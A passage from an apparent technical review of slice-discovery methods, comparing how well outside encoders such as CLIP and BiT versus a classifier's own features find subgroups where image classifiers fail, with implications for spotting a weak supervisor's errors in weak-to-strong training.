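For photographs and X-rays, the classifier under test was a ResNet-18, a small image network, trained from random weights for at most ten passes through the data. Eyuboglu and colleagues required its accuracy to be at least ten points lower in the slice than outside it. However, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, checked the 886 publicly available photograph settings and found some planted slices on which the classifier did better than it did overall. This may be partly because some settings are weak, since 1 per cent of wrong labels can hardly lower accuracy by ten points. The benchmark counts a miss when a search doesn't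 return such a slice, even though the search has made no mistake. This lowers the scores of all embeddings, though there is no obvious reason it should favour one over another.

### Trained and simulated classifiers

A trained classifier may also fail on groups that nobody planted. A search that returns one of these groups instead of the planted slice scores badly, even though it found a real weakness. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore added settings with simulated classifiers. They drew each input's predicted probability at random from a distribution that depends only on the correct label and on whether the input is in the slice. The simulated classifier is right 40 per cent of the time inside the slice and 75 per cent outside it for photographs, and 40 and 80 per cent for the medical data. Errors outside the slice are random, so the planted slice is probably the only coherent group on which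 the classifier does badly.

This makes the result depend heavily on the embedding. Suppose the slice makes up 10 per cent of the negative examples in a photograph setting. The simulated classifier classifies 60 per cent of the slice and 25 per cent of the other negatives as positive, so only 21 per cent of its false positives belong to the slice. Ten false positives picked at random would contain about two members of the slice. Finding more than that requires an embedding that places members of the slice close together.

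### Scores for each embedding

The table gives the average precision-at-10 with simulated classifiers.

| Data | Encoder trained with text | Encoder trained without text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | CLIP, 0.570 | BiT, about 0.48 | 0.09 |
| X-rays | ConVIRT, 0.765 | BiT, 0.695 | 0.07 |
| Brain recordings | CLIP-style encoder, 0.697 | Seizure classifier, 0.532 | 0.17 |

BiT is an image network pretrained on labelled photographs without captions. ConVIRT learns from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained it on data from 70 per cent of the patients in the X-ray collection, leaving out those whose images they used for slice discovery. The difference is least certain for the brain recordings, which had only 30 settings. The 95 per cent confidence intervals there just overlap, at 0.605 to 0.784 and 0.459 to 0.608.

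On photographs, an untrained ResNet-50 scored about 0.34, 23 points below CLIP. A simulated classifier has no features or training history, so all three encoders are equally unrelated to it. The difference between CLIP and the untrained network must therefore come from what CLIP has learned, which is good evidence that a stronger encoder helps.

With trained classifiers, Eyuboglu and colleagues could also test the classifier's own features. On photographs, they found no difference between CLIP and BiT, and both beat the classifier's own features by nearly 15 points. CLIP's training on captions therefore gave it no advantage here. A summary from Stanford AI Lab reports that embeddings trained on images and text together beat single-modality ones by at least 9 points, but on photographs this is true only with simulated classifiers, and on X-rays the gain with simulated classifiers was 7 points.

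Yu and colleagues also found that training the encoder on captions made little difference. They ran their own slice discovery method with three outside encoders to look for errors by a ResNet-50 that recognises blond hair. This classifier recognised 76.4 per cent of blond people overall, but 33.8 and 29.3 per cent in the groups found with two versions of CLIP, and 32.8 per cent in the group found with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels. The last encoder has the same architecture as the classifier, so an outside encoder need not be larger than the classifier to find a group with many errors. Yu and colleagues did not try the classifier's own features.

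CLIP's remaining advantage over BiT is that it can describe a slice in words. In the photograph settings, *Domino* ranked the slice's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases for 35 per cent of rare slices, 41 per cent of correlation slices and 39 per cent of noisy-label slices. A user with BiT's embedding would have to look through the images in each group or give them to another model to describe.

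The clustering method matters as well as the embedding. When Eyuboglu and colleagues kept the text-trained embeddings fixed and changed the clustering method, the mixture model scored 0.639 on rare and noisy-label slices in photographs. The next-best method, from Sohoni and colleagues, scored about half as much. Even with an outside encoder, the complete *Domino* method identified only 36 per cent of the 1,235 planted slices.

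### Why own features do better on correlation slices

On photographs, the gap between CLIP and the classifier's own features was much smaller for correlation slices than for rare or noisy-label slices. Since 520 of the 984 photograph settings contain correlation slices, the gap on the rest must be well above the overall average. For example, if the gap were 5 points on correlation slices and 15 on average over all settings, it would average about 26 on the others. On X-rays, the classifier's own features did worst of all the embeddings on rare and noisy-label slices but were competitive on correlation slices.

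Eyuboglu and colleagues attribute this to the information the classifier uses to make its predictions. A classifier that relies on glasses to detect neckties must represent glasses in its features, so those features will separate people with glasses from the rest, even among people without a tie. A classifier can recognise food without separating hay from other food. The smallest difference in accuracy the benchmark was meant to allow was ten points. Between two equally large groups of the same class, a difference of that size guarantees only that the features can tell the groups apart 55 per cent of the time.

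The gap may also shrink partly because the choice of embedding matters less on correlation slices in photographs. On these slices, the mixture model did worse than a baseline that ignores embeddings and returns the cells of the confusion matrix. In the example above of 10,000 people and a correlation of 0.8, 500 of the people without a tie wear glasses and 4,500 do not. If a classifier wrongly predicts a tie for half of the first group and 1 per cent of the second, it makes 295 false positives, of which 250, or 85 per cent, are people with glasses. Comparing predictions with correct labels would therefore find most of the slice without an embedding.

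All these scores rely on correct labels. A weak supervisor's own features could therefore score well on correlation slices and still be useless for flagging inputs that have only a weak label, as with the cows and camels on sand.

It is less clear which type of slice is easiest to find. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that scores were generally lower on rare slices than on the other two types, whichever embedding they used. They suggest that a search has too few examples of a rare slice to work with. When Yu and colleagues ran *Domino* with CLIP on the public photograph settings, they found a different order:

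| Slice type | Settings | Precision-at-10 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 118 | 52.5% | 37.7% |
| Correlation | 520 | 36.2% | 29.9% |
| Noisy label | 248 | 51.7% | 31.3% |

The order may differ because Yu and colleagues kept only the worst-performing slice in each setting, or because the public release lacks 59 of the 177 rare settings in photographs. Average precision scores the ranking of the whole list of examples, not just the first ten. It was much lower than precision-at-10 on noisy-label slices, so the members of these slices are harder to find after the first few. This matters to someone who wants to remove every wrong label from a slice, because they need the whole list to be ranked well.

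### Noisy labels and the faults of a weak supervisor

Noisy-label slices are the benchmark's closest match to a weak supervisor's faults. In both cases, wrong labels concentrate on a recognisable kind of input and are then used to train another model. Eyuboglu and colleagues' survey includes a failure very similar to weak-to-strong training, with hand-written rules as the weak supervisor and a classifier as the student. Researchers used the rules to label heart scans, then trained the classifier on these labels to recognise malformed aortic valves. Such rules may miss a whole group of patients, and the classifier may then do badly on them.

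In the rare and correlation settings, the classifier under test corresponds to the weak supervisor. In the noisy-label settings, it was trained on faulty labels, so its features are more like those of a student already trained on weak labels. The poor X-ray results in the noisy-label settings are a reason to take the student's embedding before it trains on the weak labels, although a small image network trained from random weights is only loosely comparable to a large pretrained student.

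The match is also imperfect because the benchmark's wrong labels are random. A supervisor that relies on backgrounds may call every cow on sand a camel. In a noisy-label slice, at most 30 per cent of the cows on sand would have a wrong label, and the photographs would not show which ones. Even an embedding that isolated the slice perfectly could show only that up to three in ten of its labels were wrong. Dropping every label in the slice would lose at least seven correct labels for every three wrong ones.

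If most labels in the slice are correct, a classifier that doesn't memorise its training data should still learn to give the correct answer there. Eyuboglu and colleagues assume that training and validation data come from the same distribution, so the validation labels presumably contain the same mistakes. Many apparent errors would then be correct predictions scored against wrong labels. Such a classifier would have little need to keep the slice separate in its features, which may be why searches in its own embedding space did badly.

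A real weak supervisor's errors combine the two types. They affect the student the way noisy labels do, but they may have a consistent cause, such as the supervisor's reliance on the background, as in a correlation slice. The supervisor's own features might therefore describe its errors better than the benchmark's noisy-label results suggest.

### Strength and independence

CLIP and BiT have stronger features than the classifier's own because they learned from far more varied data. They also had no part in the classifier's training, so they need not miss the same things it does. Either difference could explain the gap of nearly 15 points with trained classifiers, and both may well contribute. The simulated classifiers show that strength matters when every encoder is equally independent, but they cannot show what independence adds because they have no features of their own to compare.

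Two further comparisons would help separate the effects of independence and strength. One would use an encoder that is independent but no stronger than the classifier, such as another ResNet-18 trained from random weights on the same images for a different task. If it beat the classifier's own features, independence would matter in its own right. The other would use a classifier fine-tuned from CLIP, whose features would be strong but not independent. If they did as well as the original CLIP's, strength would be the likelier explanation.

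In weak-to-strong training, the value of an outside encoder depends partly on whether strength or independence matters more for finding errors. If strength matters more, the strong student's features should do well and the user needs no third model. An outside encoder could find errors that those features miss if independence matters more, because the student and its supervisor may have learned from much of the same text and may share some blind spots. Strength and independence may not always be enough, since an experiment on synthetic shapes gave the opposite result. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) even treat independence as a drawback, because an encoder with no connection to the model can explain the model's errors only indirectly.

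Another advantage of the outside encoders was that their training data often named the attributes behind the slices. BiT's public versions learned from ImageNet labels, and the rare slices in photographs are ImageNet subclasses. Eyuboglu and colleagues assume that an encoder's training text mentions attributes that may correlate with the label, such as a patient's age. In all three of their printed EEG examples, the slice consists of young patients, and the best-matching reports mention young age. The EEG encoder had the same architecture as the seizure classifiers in the benchmark, so its higher score probably came from the reports rather than a larger network. Someone looking for an unknown slice can't check whether an encoder's training text mentioned it.

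The classifiers under test, by contrast, had learned only from the data for their own task. A weak supervisor in weak-to-strong training is usually a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. Its features should contain many distinctions that its labelling task never required, so the gap between its features and an outside encoder's may well be smaller than in these experiments.

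## Blind spots planted by mislabelling training images

Plumb and colleagues ran Domino on the same classifiers of drawn shapes with two embeddings, and the classifiers' own features did better than CLIP. The discovery rate, the share of planted slices that a method covers, was 0.80 with the classifiers' own features and 0.64 with CLIP. But on the photographs in Domino's own benchmark, a classifier's own features had scored nearly 15 points lower than outside encoders. The two experiments differed in how the slices were planted as well as in the kind of image, because Plumb and colleagues planted theirs by teaching the classifiers wrong labels.

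### Shapes with a complete list of blind spots

Plumb and colleagues use the term "blind spot" for a slice of data on which a classifier does badly. Their benchmark, SpotCheck, consists of computer-drawn images that have a plain or speckled background and can contain squares, rectangles, circles and text. An object can be blue or orange, solid or striped, normal or small. In each dataset, six to eight of these features vary, each taking one of its two values at random. The classifier, a ResNet-18, has to detect whether an image contains a square.

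Each classifier has one to three planted slices, and five to seven features define each slice. For example, one slice contains the images with a speckled background, some text, and a striped square of a particular colour. About one in 16 of the images with a square belongs to this slice. Adding two more features to its definition would reduce that to about one in 64.

To plant a slice, Plumb and colleagues gave every image in it the wrong label in the training and validation data, but kept the test labels correct. The classifiers were then right on 99 per cent of images outside the planted slices and on almost none inside. Few errors remained outside the planted slices to form other coherent groups, so the list of slices is complete. In Domino's benchmark, only the simulated classifiers had anything similar.

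Plumb and colleagues tuned the methods on 20 configurations and tested each method on 100 others. Each configuration had its own dataset, slices and classifier. They set both thresholds at 0.8, one for the share of a returned group that lies in a slice and the other for the share of the slice that is found. A method could return at most ten groups. It received only test images that contained a square, so the true class was known and the same for every image. SpotCheck therefore tests how well an embedding describes errors, not how well it flags them without gold labels.

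A method may hardly need an embedding to find a single planted slice. Suppose 100 of 1,600 images with a square belong to the slice. A classifier that gets all of these wrong, and 1 per cent of the others, makes 115 errors. Images from the slice would make up 87 per cent of a group containing every error, and the group would pass both thresholds. With two such slices, there would be 214 errors, fewer than half of them from each slice, so a group containing every error would count towards neither. The embedding then has to separate the two slices, even though the classifier gives the same wrong answer on both.

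### Changing only the embedding

Plumb and colleagues compared Domino with three other methods. Their own method, PlaneSpot, uses scvis to reduce the classifier's features to two dimensions, adds the classifier's confidence as a third, and clusters the result with a Gaussian mixture model. Spotlight searches the classifier's features for regions where the loss is high. Barlow fits a decision tree to the features of a separate network trained to withstand adversarial changes to its inputs.

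The table also gives results for photographs from the COCO and OpenImages collections. Their thresholds were looser, so discovery rates are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Embedding | Shapes, discovery rate | Shapes, false discovery rate | COCO, discovery rate | OpenImages, discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | Own features | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Spotlight | Own features | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
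| Domino | CLIP | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Domino, modified | Own features | 0.80 | 0.02 | not reported | not reported |
| Barlow | Separate robust network | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

Most rows differ in both embedding and clustering method, and only the two Domino rows isolate the effect of the embedding. Replacing CLIP with the classifier's own features raised the discovery rate by 16 points, more than three standard errors, and lowered the false discovery rate from 0.07 to 0.02. This closed two thirds of the gap between Domino and PlaneSpot and brought Domino level with Spotlight.

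The tuning runs for PlaneSpot also show how useful the classifier's own features are for finding blind spots. With the weight on confidence set to zero, PlaneSpot clustered images using only the two-dimensional map of those features, and its discovery rate was still 0.57. A small weight on confidence raised the rate to 0.95. Confidence is very informative here because every image contains a square, so low confidence in "square" means an error.

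How a method compresses the features can matter as much as which model they come from. On 50 further configurations, PlaneSpot had a discovery rate of 0.85 with two scvis dimensions, 0.70 with two principal components and 0.53 with 16 scvis dimensions. Poor results from a model's own features may therefore be due to the compression rather than the embedding.

Clustering can also lose a distinction that the embedding contains. Every method did worse as the number of planted slices rose, and many of the failures came from merging several slices into one group. Plumb and colleagues inspected PlaneSpot's maps for ten configurations where it had merged slices most badly. In eight of the maps, the slices were easy to tell apart by eye.

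### Which attributes define the slice

Plumb and colleagues compared slices whose definitions did or did not involve stripes, the presence of a circle, or the square's position above or below the centre of the image. The success of PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which used the classifier's own features, varied less with these attributes than that of Domino and Barlow. All four methods had more trouble with slices defined by position.

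This is useful to someone who doesn't know what kind of slice to expect. In an outside encoder's embedding space, some attributes affect distances more than others, and these attributes don't change with the classifier being tested. Training adjusts a classifier's own features to the attributes that its labels depend on, so those attributes should stand out more. However, this comparison was between complete methods, so part of the difference may come from their clustering.

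### The same methods on photographs

For the COCO experiments, Plumb and colleagues trained classifiers to detect an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture, and again mislabelled every training image in the chosen slices. Some slices were one kind of object, such as zebras, and others were narrower, such as elephants with people or bicycles without a backpack. The planting didn't always work, so they kept a configuration only if the classifier's recall, the share of positive images it recognised, was at least 20 points lower in each planted slice than outside it. Of 90 configurations, 65 passed. Both thresholds were 0.5.

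Spotlight did better than Domino on shapes but much worse on these photographs. PlaneSpot still did better than Domino, but only by about one and a half standard errors. When Plumb and colleagues replaced scvis with two principal components, PlaneSpot's discovery rate fell from 0.48 to 0.33. Methods using the classifier's own features therefore had discovery rates of 0.14, 0.33 and 0.48, and Domino's rate with CLIP, 0.38, is within that range.

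The ranking of the methods also depended on the number of planted slices. Domino did better than PlaneSpot when a classifier had a single broad slice, such as zebras, and worse when it had several. Domino's benchmark used classifiers with a single planted slice, as Plumb and colleagues point out, so the two benchmarks may disagree less than their overall averages suggest.

In OpenImages, the task was to distinguish birds from other animals, and each slice was a kind of bird, such as chickens. At least half of each group still had to lie within a slice, but the groups only had to cover 30 per cent of that slice. Over about 50 configurations, PlaneSpot, Domino and Spotlight scored between about 0.57 and 0.61, with standard errors of 0.04 to 0.05, which are too large to rank them. The classifiers had been pretrained on ImageNet, whose labels include many kinds of bird, so their features probably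 distinguished chickens from eagles before they saw the mislabelled images.

Plumb and colleagues reported results for changing Domino's embedding only on the synthetic images, so neither set of photographs shows which embedding would work better if the rest of the method stayed the same. Outside encoders have nevertheless become the usual choice. Yu and colleagues say that earlier work generally adopted them, and they used CLIP for images and BERT for text in their own work.

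### Does CLIP suit drawn shapes?

Plumb and colleagues suggest that CLIP is better suited to photographs because it learned from web images and their captions. Few of those images would have looked like a striped square on a speckled background. This would explain why Domino did worse than Spotlight on shapes but better on COCO, even though wrong labels created the planted slices in both.

Other work on CLIP supports part of this explanation. A SpotCheck slice depends on which properties belong to which object, so a striped square beside a solid circle differs from a solid square beside a striped circle. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, report that CLIP struggles to match such combinations between images and text. Yet information about the objects can be recovered from its image embeddings alone. In a test described in *CLIP Behaves like a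 Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), each image contains many green spheres and red cubes, and some also contain a single red sphere. Linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings could detect the red sphere.

CLIP's embedding therefore contains at least some of the distinctions that define slices like these. But Domino has to find the slices by clustering, which can miss distinctions that a trained linear classifier detects. According to *HiBug2* (2025), embedding spaces such as CLIP's are entangled, which makes it hard to cluster data by the attributes that matter for a particular task. CLIP's weakness on drawn shapes may thus come from how it arranges the images rather than from what it leaves out. Domino would also have trouble naming such slices, because that step does match images with text.

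### Taught errors and errors of incapacity

Another explanation, inferred from how Plumb and colleagues planted the slices, is that the wrong labels taught the classifier to recognise those slices. A classifier that learns the wrong label for every speckled image with text and a striped square must recognise those images to get nearly all of them wrong and nearly everything else right. By contrast, a classifier that overlooks hay when it detects food, because it saw too few examples, doesn't need to represent hay as a distinct group to fail on it.

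The bound on accuracy gaps guarantees a clearer separation in a classifier's features when the gap is larger. Suppose a classifier is right on 99 per cent of the images with a square that fall outside a slice and on 1 per cent of those inside it. With equal numbers of each, one could tell from the features which side an image came from at least 99 per cent of the time. A gap of 20 points, the minimum in the COCO experiments, guarantees only 60 per cent.

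Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied how training affects such distinctions, using synthetic data in which they controlled which features mattered for the task. Training strengthened the relevant features and partly suppressed the irrelevant ones. In SpotCheck, a speckled background is relevant to the task of detecting squares only because some labels are wrong.

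Bai, Han and colleagues (2023) provide the closest evidence from photographs in *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise*. They labelled every CIFAR-10 airplane on the ground as an automobile. A ResNet-18 memorised these wrong labels early in training. As training continued, its features separated the mislabelled airplanes from the real automobiles, more clearly after 100 passes through the data than after ten.

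In a larger test with 20 classes, Bai and colleagues mislabelled particular subclasses, for example labelling whales as fish. With 20 per cent of labels wrong, the network reached 68.5 per cent accuracy. Retraining only its last layer on correct labels raised this to 81.7 per cent, close to the 85.3 per cent of a network trained and retrained on correct labels. When the same share of labels was wrong at random, retraining raised accuracy only from 72.3 to 73.4 per cent. Compared with random mistakes, the concentrated ones had harmed the last layer more and the features much less.

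### Weighing the two explanations

Neither explanation accounts for all the results. If errors taught by wrong labels were the whole explanation, the model's own features should also do well on COCO, but Spotlight, which uses them, did badly there. This may be partly because the model learned the wrong labels less thoroughly, since a slice needed only a 20-point gap in recall to count as a blind spot. Spotlight's settings were chosen on drawn shapes and may also have suited photographs poorly.

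CLIP's suitability for photographs cannot explain the differences between slice types within Domino's benchmark. The classifier's own features came much closer to CLIP on correlation slices, where the classifier relied on an attribute and so had to represent it. In the noisy-label slices, at most 30 per cent of the labels were wrong, which may be too few to teach the classifier those errors. When Plumb and colleagues tried that rate on 50 SpotCheck configurations, the classifier learned the intended blind spots in only five. At 50 per cent, it learned them in 36.

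They also tried to create errors closer to those caused by incapacity by leaving the whole slice out of the training data. This failed in all 50 configurations because the classifiers still recognised squares in combinations they had never seen. Drawn shapes are apparently too easy for a missing group to cause many errors, so SpotCheck in its present form can't be used to compare errors taught by wrong labels with errors caused by incapacity.

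A difference in training may also have helped the classifier's own features. Plumb and colleagues describe planting slices by fine-tuning a pretrained model, whereas the photograph classifiers in Domino's benchmark started from random weights. Pretraining would teach a classifier to make distinctions that its own task never required.

Running Domino on the COCO classifiers' own features would help to decide between the explanations, because those classifiers learned their errors from mislabelled training images, but the images are photographs rather than drawn shapes. If the classifiers' own features still beat CLIP's, the drawn shapes cannot be the whole reason for the SpotCheck result. If CLIP's features outperformed them, CLIP's suitability for photographs would be the better explanation, at least for slices that are only partly learned.

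### Planted and natural blind spots

Plumb and colleagues doubt whether planted blind spots resemble natural ones. They think it unlikely that every image in a natural blind spot was mislabelled during training, and they call it an open question whether training on wrong labels affects how well the methods perform. They planted blind spots this way because it was the most reliable option.

The COCO results have further weaknesses. As in Domino's benchmark, the trained classifiers probably had natural blind spots besides the planted ones. Narrow slices were also harder to plant, so dropping the configurations in which planting failed reduced their share. Narrow slices made up 54 per cent of the successfully planted slices when Plumb and colleagues tried to plant one per classifier, but 40 per cent when the target was three. This favours methods that are good at finding broad slices.

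A weak supervisor trained on correct labels, like the one in Mallen and Belrose's experiments, did not learn its mistakes from wrong labels, so SpotCheck is weak evidence for using the supervisor's own features. The strong student does learn from wrong labels, and fine-tuning might make some of them easier to find. Bai and colleagues cluster a network's features separately for each label, then treat the largest cluster as correct and the smaller ones as suspect, which requires no gold labels. Applying this method to the student's features might separate the 25 cows on sand from the 475 camels that share the weak label "camel".

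It would work only if the student learned to tell those cows from the camels. In SpotCheck, the wrong labels are exceptions to a simple rule about squares, so a classifier can fit them only by recognising the exceptions. But a weak supervisor's mistakes may themselves follow a simple rule. In the cow example, a student could reproduce every weak label by looking at the background, without representing the animal.

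## Subgroups that occur without being planted

Classifiers also fail on some subgroups whose training labels are correct. Sohoni and colleagues trained image classifiers on correct labels, then looked for subgroups the classifiers did badly on. An outside encoder found the subgroup far better than the classifier's own features did on one of four datasets, but less well on the other three.

Two of the datasets are partly artificial. Waterbirds has pasted backgrounds, and Sohoni and colleagues removed 95 per cent of the 8s from a set of handwritten digits, which the classifier sorts into digits below five and the rest. The skin lesion photographs and CelebA's celebrity portraits are ordinary collections. The classifier sorts the lesions into benign and malignant, and the portraits by whether the person has blond hair. Only 6 per cent of the blond people in CelebA are men.

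### Clustering the features of each class

The method, GEORGE, trains a classifier in the usual way, takes the features of each true class separately and compresses them before clustering. The compressed version is either a two-dimensional UMAP map or a single number, the example's signed distance from the classifier's decision boundary. To choose between them, and to choose the number of clusters, GEORGE uses the silhouette score. If an example's average distance is $a$ to the other members of its cluster and $b$ to the members of the nearest other cluster, its score is

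$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score is close to 1 when clusters are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap.

The table shows how well the best-matching cluster agreed with each subgroup. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the subgroup, and recall is the share of the subgroup that lies in the cluster. The last column gives the share of training runs in which a cluster reached both values.

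| Subgroup | Features | Share of its class | Precision | Recall | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 8 | Own | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 | 80% |
| Waterbirds on land | Own | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | Own | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 | 100% |
| Benign lesions without a coloured patch | Own | about half | 0.99 | 0.59 | 100% |
| Benign lesions that needed a biopsy | Own | 23% | 0.77 | 0.92 | 70% |
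| Blond men | Own | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 | 100% |
| Blond men | BiT | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 | 100% |

A random cluster's precision would equal the subgroup's share of its class, and every cluster in the table did better than that. The lesion results are the best evidence for a classifier's own features. About half the benign photographs contain a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. Recall for lesions without a patch was 0.59 only because GEORGE split them into several clusters, and merging these would raise it above 0.97. In seven of ten runs, one cluster consisted mostly of lesions that doctors had needed a biopsy to diagnose. The classifier's AUC was 0.957 on the whole dataset but only 0.875 when the benign lesions were of this kind.

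The digit classifier's features also revealed a group that nobody had labelled. In 60 per cent of runs, 7s with a bar through the stem formed their own cluster, and the classifier's accuracy on them was below 90 per cent. But the clustering depended on the architecture. A small convolutional network separated the digits clearly in its features, much more than a network with only fully connected layers did.

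### Blond men

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 blond people, 60 of them men. At the precision and recall in the table, clustering on the classifier's own features would put 53 of the men in a cluster of about 380 people. Clustering on the features of BiT, the image network pretrained on labelled photographs, would put 41 of them in a cluster of 44. Someone looking through the larger cluster would see six women for every man and might not notice that the errors were related to gender.

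The precision of a cluster also matters when someone uses it to repair the classifier. In its final step, GEORGE trains a new classifier $f$ to minimise

$$\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of examples in cluster $g$ and $\ell$ is the loss on an example. Training therefore concentrates on the cluster with the highest average loss. Men make up 14 per cent of the cluster from the classifier's own features, so training can lower its average mainly by doing better on women. In BiT's cluster, nearly all the loss comes from men.

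| Clusters used in training | Accuracy in the worst subgroup | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.3% | 95.7% |
| From own features | 53.7% | 94.6% |
| From BiT | 87.3% | 91.5% |
| True subgroups | 89.3% | 92.8% |

BiT's clusters were almost as useful as knowing which people were men. They also gave a better estimate of the original classifier's accuracy on blond men, which was 40.3 per cent. The classifier's accuracy in the worst cluster was 33.9 per cent with BiT's features and 56.7 per cent with the classifier's own.

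However, this experiment compared BiT's 2,048 features with a single number from another classifier, each image's distance from the decision boundary. GEORGE used only this distance on CelebA, and took it from a classifier trained with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With two classes, the distance ranks the members of a class in the same order as the classifier's confidence in the correct answer. The full features of an ordinary classifier might have separated the men better.

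### Where the classifier's own features did better

Sohoni and colleagues report that on the other three datasets, BiT's clusters matched the difficult subgroups less well and led to worse results after retraining. With BiT, for example, the 8s never formed their own cluster. Sohoni and colleagues suggest that a trained classifier's features contain information about the task that a general encoder lacks, but they did not test this. Yang (2024), in *Label Efficient Group Robustness via Out of Distribution Concept Curation*, points out that GEORGE assumes the groups are easy to separate in the trained classifier's features.

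The explanation is plausible for the digits, because training on photographs rarely requires a network to distinguish an 8 from a 9. CLIP may have been poorly suited to drawn shapes for a similar reason. Waterbirds is harder to explain because it resembles CelebA in most respects. Both contain correlation slices, where the usual link between label and attribute breaks down, and GEORGE compressed the classifier's features to a single number on both. BiT should also be able to distinguish land from water.

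The difference may come from how GEORGE searches BiT's embedding. It runs k-means on the features of each class without using the classifier's predictions, so it finds whatever varies most between the images. In portraits, that seems to be gender, since BiT's clusters separated men from women with about 95 per cent accuracy among people who weren't blond. The bird images vary in species, posture and scenery, and nothing directs the clustering towards the background. If a classifier relies on the background, its errors provide that direction.

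In *FACTS*, Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) ran Domino with CLIP on Waterbirds and got a precision-at-10 of 1.0, which fits this account. Domino also uses the classifier's predictions, so an outside encoder can work on Waterbirds when the search takes errors into account. But precision-at-10 is a lenient measure, and nobody has tested the account by adding predictions to GEORGE's search of BiT's features.

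Retraining on the lesions gives little evidence about which embedding is better. Even training with the true subgroups raised the AUC for lesions without a patch only to 0.923, from 0.922 with ordinary training. Sohoni and colleagues think these lesions are inherently harder to classify. So a search can find a real weakness even when giving the group more weight in training doesn't fix it.

The silhouette score would not have helped a user choose between the two embeddings. BiT's clusters scored much lower than the classifier's on every dataset, including CelebA, where BiT's clusters were far better. High dimensionality probably explains part of this. In the earlier example of a slice shifted by 3 in one of 500 dimensions, the average distance is about 31.6 within a group and 31.8 between groups, which gives a silhouette score of about 0.004, yet a linear probe could pick out most of the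 slice. Sohoni and colleagues suggest using a small set with subgroup labels to choose an embedding, but someone looking for an unknown slice doesn't have those labels.

### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, used a linear classifier instead of clustering. For each true class, they trained a support vector machine on held-out examples to separate those a model had classified correctly from those it had got wrong. The machine gives an example with embedding $z$ the score

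$$h(z)=w\cdot z+b$$

A negative score predicts an error, and the vector $w$ is the direction in the embedding space along which the model's answers go from wrong to right.

In their main test, a ResNet-18 classified people in CelebA portraits as old or young. Old people in CelebA are more often men and young people more often women, and Jain and colleagues strengthened this correlation until the training set had four men for every woman among the old and four women for every man among the young. The network correctly classified 90.4 per cent of old men but only 54.2 per cent of old women. Jain and colleagues trained the support vector machines on 7,180 other portraits, divided equally between the four groups. With CLIP's embedding, old women and young men made up 89 per cent of the images that the machines flagged as errors, compared with 33 per cent of the dataset.

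They then changed only the embedding. An Inception network trained on ImageNet did slightly worse than CLIP, so training on captions again seems to have made little difference. With the ResNet's own features, the machines ranked the images almost exactly as the ResNet's confidence did, and this ranking was worse at picking out old women and young men.

The structure of the network makes this outcome likely. Suppose the last layer predicts "old" when $u\cdot z+c$ is positive. Among people who are old, the prediction is wrong exactly when $u\cdot z+c$ is negative. A support vector machine with $w=u$ and $b=c$ therefore separates right from wrong predictions perfectly, but it only reproduces the last layer. The network also computes its confidence from this score. Rescaling the features and training on limited data would make the support vector machine match the last layer less exactly.

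CLIP's embedding doesn't contain the network's decision, so the support vector machine has to use attributes that many of the errors share, such as gender. It may predict individual errors less accurately than it would from the network's own features, but describe them better. Jain and colleagues judge how strong an error pattern is by the machine's accuracy on held-out data. This is reasonable within one embedding but misleading for comparing embeddings, because a model's own features would score very highly just by containing its answers.

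This argument applies to describing errors when the true class is known. Among inputs that a weak supervisor labels "old", $u\cdot z+c$ is positive whether the label is right or wrong, so copying the last layer doesn't separate the errors from the correct labels. A linear classifier trained on gold-labelled inputs with the same weak label could still find another sign of error in the supervisor's features, although the calibration argument suggests that little remains to be found on familiar data. Jain and colleagues trained one classifier per true class and did not test training one per weak label.

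#### Examples the model has memorised

The network's own features failed more completely on its training images. It had learned to classify all of these images correctly, and the support vector machines built on its features predicted that it had classified every one correctly, including those of old women. Jain and colleagues suggest that the network memorised the few images of old women in its training set, so their embeddings differed from those of old women it had never seen. They did not test this, for instance by taking features from a network that had stopped training earlier.

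CLIP's embedding doesn't change as the network trains, so it could still pick out difficult training images. When Jain and colleagues doubled the weight of the images flagged with CLIP and retrained, accuracy rose from 54.2 to 56.8 per cent on old women and from 56.8 to 59.0 per cent on young men. Doubling the weight of all images of old women and young men gave 56.9 and 60.0 per cent. Upweighting the flagged images therefore worked nearly as well as upweighting the whole groups, but neither closed much of the accuracy gap.

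In weak-to-strong training, memorisation is more of a problem for the student than for the supervisor. The supervisor mostly labels inputs it did not train on, so comparing those labels with gold labels still reveals its mistakes. A student that has fitted every weak label reproduces the supervisor's mistakes on the training pool, and its features may no longer show which labels were hard to fit. This is another reason to embed the inputs with the student before it trains on them.

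The age experiment started from a natural correlation but exaggerated it. Jain and colleagues also trained a network on CelebA without changing the proportions. Women made up 39.5 per cent of the old people and 55.0 per cent of the old people the network misclassified. With CLIP, the support vector machines detected this weaker pattern better than confidence did. Jain and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of embeddings on the unaltered data.

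Another test used held-out portraits with the same imbalance as the training data, which is closer to a random sample of gold labels. CLIP still revealed the role of gender and did better than confidence. But that held-out set contained 8,100 portraits, including 1,620 of old women or young men. A random sample of 300 in the same proportions would contain only 60 such portraits.

### Strengthening the shortcut

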